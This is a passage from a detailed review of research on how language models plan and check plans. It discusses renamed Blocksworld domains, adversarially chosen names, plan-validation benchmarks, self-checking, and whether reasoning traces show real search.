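h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

where v was the later vector for the same action or predicate. They rescaled the result to the original length and let the model continue. The test used 100 tasks that had not supplied any of the vectors.

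Accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld rose by at most 11 percentage points. That figure comes from the best of four layers, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect. The average gains over 14 sets of names were much smaller. At layer 20, vectors from the same set of names added 1.6 points and vectors averaged over all sets added 1.8, while random vectors lowered accuracy by 0.4.

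The evidence that the encodings cause better planning is suggestive but weak. Three of the eight average gains that the paper reports for later vectors passed a one-sided 5 per cent test, but none would pass after the usual correction for eight tests. In a smaller experiment, vectors for the wrong actions helped about as much as the right ones at later layers. There is better evidence from subtracting vectors, where removing an action's own vector lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than removing another action's vector.

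The encodings could still play a larger role than the small effects indicate. The intervention covered only 1,000 tokens of traces that often ran to 15,000 or more, and the model could work out the same information later. Random vectors in the early layers also raised accuracy, possibly because they weakened the words' misleading meanings.

### Lost hints without recall

Names can help even in a domain that is new to a model, because they suggest what each action is for. The rules define exactly what "deposit" does, but the word also indicates why someone would do it.

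*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write programs that solve any task in a domain. The programs solved every test task in all eight domains, but solved none when the researchers replaced the names with generic ones such as "action1" and "predicate1". Two of the domains, one about trading and one about academic research, were new, so GPT-4o could not have remembered solutions to them. Because the score was zero in every domain, a technical fault is possible. If the result is right, renaming can cause complete failure even when the model has no solutions to remember.

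Giving the tasks a new theme removes familiar words but leaves some hints. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) compares original domains with "costumed" versions, which tell a different story, and anonymised versions, which replace names with codes. It concludes from tests with GPT-4o that models can reason about strategies they have not simply memorised, as long as the names still relate to the real world. A model that handles a new theme but fails with codes probably depends more on meaningful words than on one familiar story.

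Meaningful names do not always help. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), language models wrote programs that estimate how far a state is from the goal. Without meaningful names, the programs solved at least three more problems in three domains and did worse in two. The effect of renaming also varied widely between domains for a small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained and tested on anonymised tasks.

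### Names chosen to cause failure

Obadinma and Zhu searched for the names that would most harm a model's planning. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to rename everything in a task, rewarding it when another model's plan failed on the renamed task. The table shows the share of small Blocksworld tasks that each of two reasoning models solved in one attempt.

| Names | DeepSeek R1 | o4-mini |
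|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
| Deceptive words, before training | 55% | 72% |
| Names chosen after training | 33% | 40% |

The trained model's names were the hardest for both models. But o4-mini did much better with words chosen to be misleading than with random ones, which again shows that the effect of a set of names is hard to predict.

The same method also cut R1's success rate from 97 to 29 per cent on a much easier problem, in which an agent has to reach an object on a four-by-four grid. The task needs hardly any search, and a route is easy to find once the actions are understood. R1 must therefore have had trouble interpreting the task or using the information in it.

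A further experiment suggests that the difficulty lies in using the information. Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to use the task description to replace each strange name with an ordinary one. R1 recovered most of the meanings, even for names that had made its plans fail, and then planned well with the translated description. It could interpret the names and could solve the task, but often failed when it had to do both at once. GPT-4 had mostly failed even when given a dictionary of the names.

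R1 also recovered when it was told that its plan had failed and could try again, solving 76 per cent of the Blocksworld tasks with the most harmful names within three attempts. Results with these names show how badly a model can do in the worst case, which matters if an attacker can choose the names, but they are weak evidence of how it performs with unfamiliar names in general.

Longer text may also cause a drop. Obadinma and Zhu found that long inputs and improbable text were not the main reasons for failure in their experiments, but their tasks were small. Length could matter more on the competition tasks. If each step of a 1,000-step plan contains three names and each new name takes four extra tokens, the plan alone grows by 12,000 tokens. The model also has to copy every name exactly, because one wrong letter makes the plan invalid.

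### Recognising a renamed domain

A model that scores only slightly lower after the names are changed may have recognised the domain by its structure and recalled the usual strategy, rather than working out its solution from the rules.

In its traces, QwQ explicitly identified the random-string version as Blocksworld, matched each string to a familiar action and stopped after about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that its training data contained some version of Mystery Blocksworld. They did not see this recognition with the other sets of names. QwQ scored higher on the random strings than on any other renamed version, even though the strings contain no meaningful words. Random strings had been harder than misleading words for o1-preview.

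Recognition did not solve the whole problem, since QwQ's 65 per cent was still far below its standard score.

The same question arises for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose traces show that it recognised some of the competition domains despite the random strings. Its 231 solved tasks are good evidence that it no longer needs familiar words to plan, but weaker evidence that it can find a strategy for an unfamiliar problem. Testing for that ability requires new rules, or at least a description that disguises the structure as well as the names, such as Blocksworld restated as a graph-rewriting problem.

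## Checking a plan instead of writing one

Another way to test whether a model works from the rules is to give it a finished plan and ask whether the plan is valid. Remembering a solution or knowing a general strategy helps less here, because the answer depends on the details of that particular plan.

In principle, checking a plan is far easier than writing one, which may require searching a large share of a task's states. A validator such as VAL goes through the plan once, so checking a plan of L actions in a task with n facts takes at most about L × n simple operations. However, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* against expecting the same gap in language models. Unlike a validator, a model can skip steps of a check or get them wrong, and it can write a plan by following a familiar pattern without checking anything. In one of PlanBench's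 eight tests, models judge a given plan. In 2023, they did better on this test than on writing plans, but still poorly.

### Where errors enter

A model can misjudge a plan by making a mistake in testing an action's preconditions, updating the state or comparing the final state with the goal. This plan for the three-block task is invalid because stack(a,b) deletes clear(b), which pickup(b) requires: unstack(c,a), putdown(c), pickup(a), stack(a,b), pickup(b), stack(b,c). A model that fails to delete clear(b) will accept the fifth action, and so will one that tracks the state correctly but never checks the preconditions of pickup(b). A model that only looks for actions that achieve the goals will find stack(a,b) and stack(b,c) and approve the whole plan.

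Each of these mistakes leads to a false positive, the approval of an invalid plan. Mistakes can also cause false negatives. A model that doesn't account for putdown(c) emptying the hand will reject pickup(a), even though the action is applicable.

The type of error hints at how a model checks plans. A model that examines every step and rejects the plan if any step seems invalid would produce many false negatives on long plans, because each additional step is another chance to misjudge a valid one. A model that skims the plan and approves it if it looks plausible would mostly produce false positives.

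### Choosing an answer and writing one

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) divides reasoning about plans into seven kinds of question, in yes/no and multiple-choice form. The questions cover 13 domains: 11 from classical planning, a household environment called ALFWorld, and a new domain called Swap, in which people trade items.

The multiple-choice questions on plan validation always have the same four options: the sequence contains a malformed action, contains an inapplicable action, runs to the end but misses the goal, or is a valid plan. The researchers created the faulty sequences by altering valid plans, for example by replacing the last part with random applicable actions that don't reach the goal.

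With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 62 per cent of the yes/no validation questions correctly and 54 per cent of the multiple-choice ones. o1-preview reached 90 and 63 per cent. Guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent.

Kokel and colleagues also trained a small model, IBM's Granite 8B, on questions from eight of the domains. In the five domains left out of training, its average score over all question types rose from 45 to 81 per cent on yes/no questions and from 17 to 71 per cent on multiple-choice ones. Its plan-writing score on PlanBench nearly doubled in Blocksworld but hardly changed in Logistics, though it had been trained on questions from both. Training a model to answer questions about plans evidently does not always make it better at writing them.

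*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer options with open questions, because a planner has no list of options to choose from, and added an eighth question type. The set has 1,040 questions, ten for each type in each domain. The table shows scores for o1-preview, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the Qwen model with reasoning before each answer, and its breakdown covers six of the eight types.

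| Type | What the model has to write | o1-preview | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is applicable now | 44% | 0% | 39% |
| Progression | All facts that an action makes true, and all that it makes false | 89% | 79% | 76% |
| Validation | The position of the first inapplicable action in a faulty plan | 26% | 70% | 93% |
| Justification | The given plan without one or two unnecessary actions | 46% | 5% | – |
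| Reachability | A fact that can never become true, or "None" | 66% | 68% | 57% |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become applicable, or "None" | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| Landmarks | A fact that every plan must make true on the way to the goal | 56% | 49% | 54% |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal one step closer | 80% | 78% | – |

Checking a plan requires only the skills behind the first three types of question, plus a comparison with the goal. The questions about reachability, landmarks and the next action are in general as hard as planning, and Kokel and colleagues sometimes need a planner to score the answers. To check a model's answer that a fact can never become true, they make that fact the goal. If the planner finds a plan, the answer is wrong.

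The scores of the older reasoning models probably understate their ability. Kokel and colleagues capped answers at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for GPT-OSS, but o1-preview had used an average of 5,705 tokens on the multiple-choice questions of the original ACPBench. DeepSeek R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, on six of the eight types, probably because the cap cut off many of its answers. The study's conclusion that the extra computation of reasoning models brings only moderate gains is therefore poorly supported. Huang and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B use up to 32,768 tokens, and it scored 93 per cent on validation, compared with a best score of 78 per cent in the earlier study, from o1-mini.

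Strict scoring also lowers some results. An applicability answer counts only if it lists exactly the right actions, and partial credit would raise o1-preview's score from 44 to 57 per cent. On validation, 86 per cent of o1-preview's wrong answers missed the correct position by one, so about nine in ten of all its answers were right or off by one. Some of these misses were too high and others too low, so counting from zero cannot explain all of them.

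The validation questions are easier than real checking in one respect, because every plan contains an inapplicable action and the model only has to find it. Qwen's score of 93 per cent therefore does not show how often it would approve a faulty plan without being told that there was a fault, or whether it would detect a plan that fails to reach its goal.

### One planning ability or two

Huang and colleagues used the 1,040 questions to check whether the scores reflect a single planning ability. They tested 11 open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters each. The models answered immediately, reasoned before answering, or worked as agents that kept lists of visited states and dead ends in files.

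The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each combination of a model and a way of answering counts as one test-taker. In the version that the researchers chose, the probability that test-taker i answers question j correctly is

p_ij = σ(θ_i1 − b_j1) × σ(θ_i2 − b_j2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

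θ_i1 and θ_i2 are the test-taker's two abilities, and b_j1 and b_j2 are the question's difficulty for each. The function σ turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, being strong in one ability cannot make up for being weak in the other. If the first ability exceeds the difficulty by 3 and the second falls short by 2, the probabilities are about 95 and 12 per cent, so the chance of success is about 11 per cent. If the formula instead added the differences before applying σ, the chance would be about 73 per cent.

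The evidence for two abilities is moderate. The researchers compared the versions on an earlier set of results from nine models, each answering in three ways, which made 27 test-takers. The version with two abilities correctly predicted 86.1 per cent of the answers they had held back, compared with 84.7 per cent for a version with one. Two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters, AIC and BIC, also favour two abilities. However, BIC's penalty depends on the sample size, and the published values correspond to a sample of nine. With a sample of 27, BIC would favour a single ability.

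Applicability, progression and validation depend mostly on the first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks depend mostly on the second, structural enumeration. In a regression across all the models, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Reasoning before answering raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. Working as an agent raised operational reasoning by 1.97 and lowered structural enumeration by 1.19.

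Larger models can still do better on questions about reachability and landmarks. Qwen3.5-27B answered 57 per cent of the reachability questions and 54 per cent of the landmark questions correctly, compared with averages of about 29 per cent in the same reasoning mode. Because every question requires both abilities, the formula can attribute such gains to the first. Scores stayed near zero only on questions that make especially high demands on the second ability, such as those about action reachability.

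The models were much better at recognising an impossible action than at coming up with one. When they reasoned before answering, they answered 3 per cent of the open questions on action reachability correctly, but 69 per cent of the multiple-choice versions. In one Logistics task, a correct answer was to unload a package from the plane at a place without an airport. The model instead named a flight between two airports, which the plane could make immediately. It had inferred which places were airports from the plane's starting position and overlooked the list in the task.

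To test whether the models lacked an overview of what is reachable, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable facts or actions. Its score rose from 57 to 70 per cent on reachability but only from 7 to 10 per cent on action reachability, and it fell from 54 to 52 per cent on landmarks. A missing overview can therefore explain only part of the difficulty. Letting the model analyse its failures and try again raised its landmark score to 65 per cent, so general-purpose methods can help with these questions too.

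In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the internal vectors of Qwen3.5 models whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe's average accuracy was 0.66, while the models' own judgements were right half the time. In 32 per cent of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, which the researchers interpret as a failure to express information that the model had. But if the probe's errors were unrelated to the model's, this would happen in 33 per cent of cases (0.66 × 0.50). The probe also learned from the correct answers, so its success shows that the vectors contain useful information but not that the model can use it. The probe did best on progression, at 0.88, and reached about 0.58 on landmarks and action reachability.

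Huang and colleagues tested no frontier models, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and they accept that larger models may have abilities that the ones they tested lack. Their study therefore shows a flat trend in the second ability only for models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### When a model can learn to check longer plans

Sarrof and colleagues study theoretically whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, can check longer plans once it has learned to check short ones. They find that the answer depends on how actions change facts in a domain.

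The easiest domains to check are delete-free, meaning that actions only add facts. A fact is then true if it held at the start or if any action so far has added it. The next class is what they call well-formed domains, in which every effect of an action really changes something. An action never adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Additions and deletions of a fact must therefore alternate, and the checker can work out whether the fact is true by counting:

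(1 if the fact held at the start, otherwise 0) + number of additions − number of deletions.

The count is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. Blocksworld, as defined earlier, is well-formed. In the invalid three-block plan, clear(b) is true at the start and stack(a,b) deletes it once, so its count is 0 when pickup(b) requires 1.

Transformers suit this method because their attention mechanism can gather information from the whole text at once, which lets them count how often something occurs. Sarrof and colleagues prove that, under an idealised form of training, transformers can learn to check plans longer than those they were trained on in all delete-free and well-formed domains, even if those plans involve more objects.

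Counting additions and removals fails if actions can have no effect. Suppose a task allows adding red to a bag that already contains red, and removing red takes out all of it. After two additions and then one removal, the count is 1, but the bag contains no red. The checker has to find the last action that added or removed red. Transformers do not reliably learn to do this on texts longer than those in training.

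Domains with conditional effects, where an action's result depends on the current state, can be even harder. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. A light's state depends on whether it has been toggled an odd or even number of times, another property that transformers usually fail to learn for longer texts.

To test these predictions, the researchers trained small transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions, half of them valid, and tested the models on plans of up to 200 actions. In the domain with coloured balls and bags, accuracy on plans of 181 to 200 actions with 15 objects was 99 per cent in a well-formed version and 64 per cent in the ordinary one. When Lights Out was written with conditional effects, accuracy stayed at chance even for plan lengths from the training range. The researchers then made the puzzle well-formed by rewriting it with 512 actions,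 one for each combination of a light and a possible state of that light and its neighbours, and accuracy became almost perfect. The way a domain is written can therefore determine whether a model learns to check plans in it.

Seven of the ten domains in the 2023 Learning Track are well-formed. Corrêa and colleagues used all but Ferry, which is well-formed, and Satellite, which is not, so six of their eight domains must be well-formed. In theory, transformers can therefore learn to check long plans in most of their benchmark domains.

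The theory applies to models that give a verdict immediately. A model that reasons first can write down the state after each action and then needs to look only at the latest state. The proofs cover only some ways of encoding word positions, not the rotary encoding that many current models use. They are about checking plans, and Sarrof and colleagues point out that extending them to writing plans would be difficult.

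### Models that check their own plans

A model that can check plans should be able to find and correct mistakes in its own, but early experiments were discouraging. In 2024, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati had GPT-4 criticise its own plans and try again. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their figures, which show that self-criticism raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score from 40 to 55 per cent but reduced its Mystery Blocksworld score from 4 per cent to zero. Feedback from a validator raised the Blocksworld score to 87 per cent.

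Bohnet and colleagues got much better results with the October 2024 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The planning prompt contained 16 solved examples. The same model then checked its plan one action at a time. For each action it had to state the preconditions, verify them and write out the resulting state. If it rejected the plan, it tried again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. VAL scored the final plan but gave the model no feedback.

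The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement from validator feedback the model achieved by checking its own plans. In the Mini-Grid domain, a robot needs keys to move between rooms.

| Model and tasks | No checking | Self-checking | Validator feedback | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 40% | 55% | 87% | 32% |
| Gemini, Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
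| Gemini, Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Gemini, Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Gemini, harder Logistics | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Gemini, Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Gemini, harder Mini-Grid | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |
| Gemini, Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |

Gemini's score on the first Blocksworld set rose further, to 89.3 per cent, when it checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. Self-checking also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on this set from 68.0 to 89.5 per cent and GPT-4o's from 42.8 to 64.2. It did not help the smaller Gemma 2 27B in Blocksworld.

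On Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini's main problem was writing plans. Even with perfect feedback, it solved only 37 per cent of the tasks, so better checking could hardly have raised its score.

The instructions for checking made a large difference. On 1,000 tasks with up to seven blocks, Gemini solved about 56 per cent before any checking and 79.5 per cent with the full instructions. Leaving out the rules of the domain lowered the score with checking to 74.4 per cent, and also leaving out the numbered steps for checking each action lowered it to 64.0. With only an instruction to evaluate the plan step by step, Gemini solved 57.5 per cent, almost the same as without checking. This version also used far fewer model calls, probably because Gemini approved many faulty plans at the first attempt. The early negative results may therefore have depended partly on how the researchers asked GPT-4 to check,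 although the studies also differed in models and planning prompts.

Most of the remaining errors were false positives. The procedure favours this outcome because it stops when the model approves a plan and tries again when the model rejects one, even if the rejected plan was valid. But false negatives were rare, which suggests that the model overlooked problems more often than it invented them.

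These tasks are far smaller than the ones where models now compete with planners, and writing out every state becomes impractical on large tasks. A Blocksworld state with 477 blocks contains at least 477 facts, one for the position of each block. At five tokens per fact, writing out the state after each of 1,000 actions would take about 2.4 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's limit on the competition tasks was 65,536 tokens. A model could write down only what changes, but it would have to work out from the earlier text whether each precondition still holds.

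## Evidence of search in the models' reasoning

How much reasoning models write and which tasks they solve are better initial evidence about whether they search than the wording of their traces. A solver that searches has to check its own unfinished plans, and reasoning models often write as if they were doing this, using phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". But a trace may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

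### What each explanation predicts

If a model searches, its trace should contain alternatives that it tried and abandoned. Its effort should grow with the number of choices, not just with the length of the plan. It should also solve a reasonable share of tasks in domains that have no easy strategy.

With W towers of several blocks each, the hand can move any of the W top blocks to one of the W − 1 other towers or to the table. That makes W² possible moves, so the number of choices grows from 144 with 12 towers to 42,849 with 207.

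A model that follows a general strategy ignores nearly all of these options. Its effort should grow in proportion to the length of the plan, regardless of the number of choices. It should rarely backtrack, and it should fail on very long plans even in easy domains.

Search and strategy are hard to tell apart when the search is very well guided, because a search that never has to backtrack is in effect a strategy. When Aichmüller and colleagues trained their network, the search on many training tasks eventually examined hardly more states than the plan had steps.

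### Digging blocks out of towers

The most detailed test of these predictions comes from Google DeepMind's *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026). Bernd Bohnet, Michael Mozer and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks in which a few goal blocks are buried in towers. They increased the height of the towers, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks, first separately and then together.

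In most of the tasks, each tower contains at most one goal block. The solver has to uncover these blocks and stack them in a given order. Every block in the way costs two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. The lowest goal block stays where it is, and each of the others costs two more actions. If T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b, the cheapest plan costs

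C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1), summed over all b in T.

In the smallest task of the combined series, 50 blocks stand in six towers and the only goal is to have b3 on b16. Seven blocks are stacked above b3 and three above b16. Moving each of these ten blocks out of the way takes two actions, as does moving b3 onto b16, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. Putting every block on the table first, as Gemini often does in the competition tasks, would take 90. Gemini's plan had 22, so it did not use that strategy here, where most of the moves would have been unnecessary.

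The researchers compared Gemini with LAMA and with an optimal planner that combines A* search with the LM-Cut heuristic. Each planner had 60 seconds per task.

| Series | What grows | Tasks | Valid plans, Gemini | Optimal plans, Gemini | Valid plans, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of 12 towers, one target block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
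| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| **Total** | | 174 | 61 | 43 | 24 |

The abstract's claim that the models track the optimal cost with "near-perfect precision" holds for the valid plans in High Towers and the Grand Challenge, all 29 of which were optimal. In the two Harvest series, only 14 of the 32 valid plans were optimal. If failures are included, Gemini solved a quarter of all the tasks optimally.

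Gemini clearly solved more tasks than LAMA, but LAMA had one minute instead of its usual 30. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, 30 minutes was enough for LAMA to find longer Blocksworld plans. In High Towers, LAMA probably failed more because of grounding than search. The third task has about 600 blocks and 720,000 concrete actions, and the largest task Gemini solved has about 3,700 blocks and 28 million actions. Nearly all of these actions are irrelevant, since the solver only has to take blocks off one tower.

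Of the 24 tasks that LAMA solved, Gemini found an optimal plan for 17 and LAMA for 15. LAMA's suboptimal plans could be much longer than necessary. One had 614 actions when 238 would have been enough.

The optimal planner solved only one task, which needs five actions. (According to the paper's text, it failed on every task, but the results table lists this success.) Unlike Gemini, the planner also had to prove that no better plan existed.

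The formula also explains why optimal plans are weak evidence of search here. With one goal block per tower, the task splits into independent parts. The solver finds each goal block, clears whatever is on top of it and adds it to the new tower. The deadlocks that make optimal Blocksworld planning hard don't occur, so a short program could solve every task optimally without considering alternatives.

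### Forty-seven tokens per step

Google's interface reports how many reasoning tokens Gemini uses but does not show all of them. For successful plans, the token count grew linearly with the length of the optimal plan, at about 47 tokens per step. Tasks from every series lay close to the same line, though some had 12 towers and others more than 70.

This is what one would expect from a model that follows a general strategy. An action such as (unstack b37 b14) takes roughly ten tokens, so 47 tokens are enough to look up a block, write the step and perhaps repeat it, but not to explore many alternatives at every step.

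Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think Gemini simulates a serial procedure, though they also consider whether it has an internal map of the towers that makes lookups faster. They describe the procedure as a search algorithm that the model runs in its own context, but the model is searching for information, not comparing sequences of actions. It reads that b34 is on b3, looks for the block on b34, and continues to the top of the tower.

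Gemini's failures also look more like mistakes in carrying out a procedure than like a search that ran out of time. In High Towers, it solved all eight tasks with optimal plans of up to 275 steps, five of the eight with optimal plans of 301 to 619 steps, and none of the longer ones. Of the 20 failed plans whose lengths the paper lists for this series, ten are exactly as long as the optimal plan and three more differ by only two steps. In those cases Gemini probably had the right approach and made a slip, such as naming a wrong block, although the paper describes a binary shift from perfect plans to complete failure. On many of the largest tasks, Gemini did break down completely, once writing 55 steps where 1,321 were necessary.

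Running out of tokens does not explain most of these failures. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same 65,536-token limit as Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would reach that limit at about 1,400 steps.

### The same tasks as graphs

The researchers also restated the tasks as a puzzle about rewriting a graph, using a prompt that doesn't mention blocks or towers. The table becomes a root node, the hand becomes a transfer node with room for one edge, and each block becomes a node with an edge from whatever it stands on. Unstacking a block becomes detaching a leaf from its parent.

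In this form Gemini solved 14 High Towers tasks, 13 Harvest tasks and 14 Grand Challenge tasks, almost as many as in the original form. Six of the Grand Challenge tasks it solved as graphs were larger than any it solved as blocks. It also failed some small ones, including the 22-step task. The paper lists only one result per task for each version, so chance may explain part of this pattern.

Gemini does not need the vocabulary of Blocksworld to find the procedure. This is evidence against simple recall of familiar text, but it isn't evidence for search over strategy, because the restated tasks split into the same independent parts. Most of the suboptimal graph plans in Harvest were exactly two steps too long, equivalent to one unnecessary move.

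Interleaved Harvest is a better test of search. Each starting tower holds two goal blocks, and the order of the new tower forces the solver to alternate between the starting towers. The shortest plan moves some goal blocks straight to their final place instead of putting them on the table first, so the solver has to identify when a direct move is possible.

Gemini solved 18 of these 50 tasks, or 36 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the ordinary Harvest series. The main text gives about 58 per cent for both, which does not match the detailed results. Only five of the plans were optimal. The other 13 were 20 to 46 per cent longer than optimal, and the researchers suspect that Gemini fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. With eight and ten towers, LAMA found optimal plans of 84 and 106 actions, while Gemini needed 110 and 132. A model that compared alternatives should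 have found some of these shorter plans.

### Domains with and without an easy strategy

The eight competition domains provide a natural experiment because only some of them have simple strategies. One way to measure this is to compare how a trained network performs with and without search. Aichmüller and colleagues tested their network both ways on the 2023 competition tasks, either taking the action it rated highest or using its ratings to guide a search. The next table compares their results with the shares of the 360 newer tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu solved. The second column gives the length of the longest example plan that the competition's organisers supplied.

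| Domain | Longest example plan | Network without search | Network with search | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 831 | 100% | 27% | 100% | 67% |
| Miconic | 1,361 | 100% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 1,786 | 100% | 79% | 76% | 64% |
| Transport | 1,083 | 73% | 57% | 67% | 73% |
| Childsnack | 879 | 41% | 29% | 98% | 51% |
| Rovers | uncertain | 24% | 11% | 36% | 69% |
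| Floortile | 3,398 | 20% | 28% | 56% | 47% |
| Sokoban | 10,546 | 14% | 32% | 33% | 49% |

Gemini's results in Spanner and Childsnack fit the idea that it follows strategies. In Spanner, a solver only needs to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate. In Childsnack, it should reserve the allergy-safe ingredients for the children who need them, and the remaining steps are routine. Childsnack is hard to solve by search because there are so many options. In the hardest competition task, 46.7 million actions are applicable at the start. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 Childsnack tasks, which would be hard to explain if it had to consider even a small fraction of such options.

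Gemini did worst in Sokoban, which has no efficient general strategy, and improved little there. Of the 84 tasks it gained between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only four were in Sokoban.

The Sokoban score is still some evidence for search. Gemini solved 33 per cent of the tasks, about the same as the network with search and more than twice as many as the network without it. A solver that never looked ahead would often push a box into a corner, although much of an easy Sokoban task only requires walking to a box and pushing it in a straight line. The comparison is rough because the network may have learned a poor policy.

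Floortile seems to be an exception, because search helps the network there, yet Gemini leads Maidu. This is probably because Floortile has a strategy that the network failed to learn. Robots cannot enter painted tiles, so they can trap themselves or cut off tiles that still need paint. Working backwards from the far end of the floor avoids this. Planners whose heuristics ignore delete effects are at a disadvantage, because those heuristics do not account for painted tiles being blocked.

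Gemini solved only 36 of the 45 Miconic tasks, although every planner solved all of them and the lift can fetch one passenger at a time. The problem is probably plan length. Fetching 470 passengers separately takes up to 1,880 actions, or about 88,000 tokens at 47 tokens per action, which is well over Gemini's limit. Language models can produce long plans, though, since GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

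Plan length may explain Gemini's results better than the need for search does. If the domains are ranked by Gemini's score and by the length of the longest example plan, shortest first, the rank correlation is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between Gemini's score and that of the network without search is 0.70. For Maidu, the correlation is 0.54 with plan length and 0.78 with the network's score. These figures leave out Rovers because the published table gives it the same plan lengths as Satellite, possibly by mistake. With only seven domains, the differences could be chance. Sokoban's low score cannot separate the two explanations, because Sokoban has by far the longest plans as well as the greatest need for search. Separating them would require Sokoban tasks with short plans and many tempting wrong moves.

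Giving models the means to search has not helped much so far. Huang and colleagues had models work as agents that recorded visited states and dead ends. Of the eight models that could use this set-up, seven were no more accurate overall than when they just reasoned before answering. However, these were small models, and they answered questions about planning instead of writing whole plans.

### Search trees in a board game

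Researchers can also examine reasoning traces directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* for four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board. Unlike in classical planning, the solver has an opponent.

Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games against one another. Full traces were available for 14 of the models, 9,696 traces in total. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves mentioned in it, starting with the candidate moves, then the opponent's possible replies, and so on. The researchers checked a sample of the trees against human annotations.

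The traces contained alternatives, and models with larger trees won more often. But the trees were shallow, with models looking at most 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, but it inferred the depth from people's choices, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Considering more candidate moves predicted a higher win rate, but looking further ahead did not once the researchers controlled for the number of candidates.

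The researchers then tested which parts of a tree best predicted the model's move. One formula scored each candidate move by the position right after it, counting features such as three pieces in a row. A second worked backwards from the deepest positions in the tree, assuming that each player would choose the best move. The first formula predicted the moves better for every model. When only one formula was right, it was the first in 1,236 cases and the second in 512.

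An experiment on three models supported the same conclusion. The researchers deleted parts of a reasoning trace and had the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32 to 60 per cent of cases, while deleting the longest discussion of another move changed it in about 1 per cent or less. When they restored only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

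The traces therefore influenced the moves, but the deeper lookahead in them apparently did not. One weakness of the experiment is that a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may also include a conclusion that the model reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the deeper analysis would not remove that conclusion.

A planner that looked only one step ahead would do badly in Sokoban, where a push can make the task unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. In domains like Spanner or Blocksworld, a planner can succeed by choosing each action with little lookahead, which is how a general policy works. The result is therefore compatible with language models' success in the domains where they do best.

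### Whether traces show the computation

Outsiders cannot read the full reasoning traces of the strongest planners. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues point out that Google's documentation describes the visible text from the Gemini models as a summary, although Corrêa and colleagues write that these models expose their reasoning tokens. A summary may leave out abandoned plans, so their absence is weak evidence against search. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the same applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They argue against interpreting even complete traces as a record of thinking.

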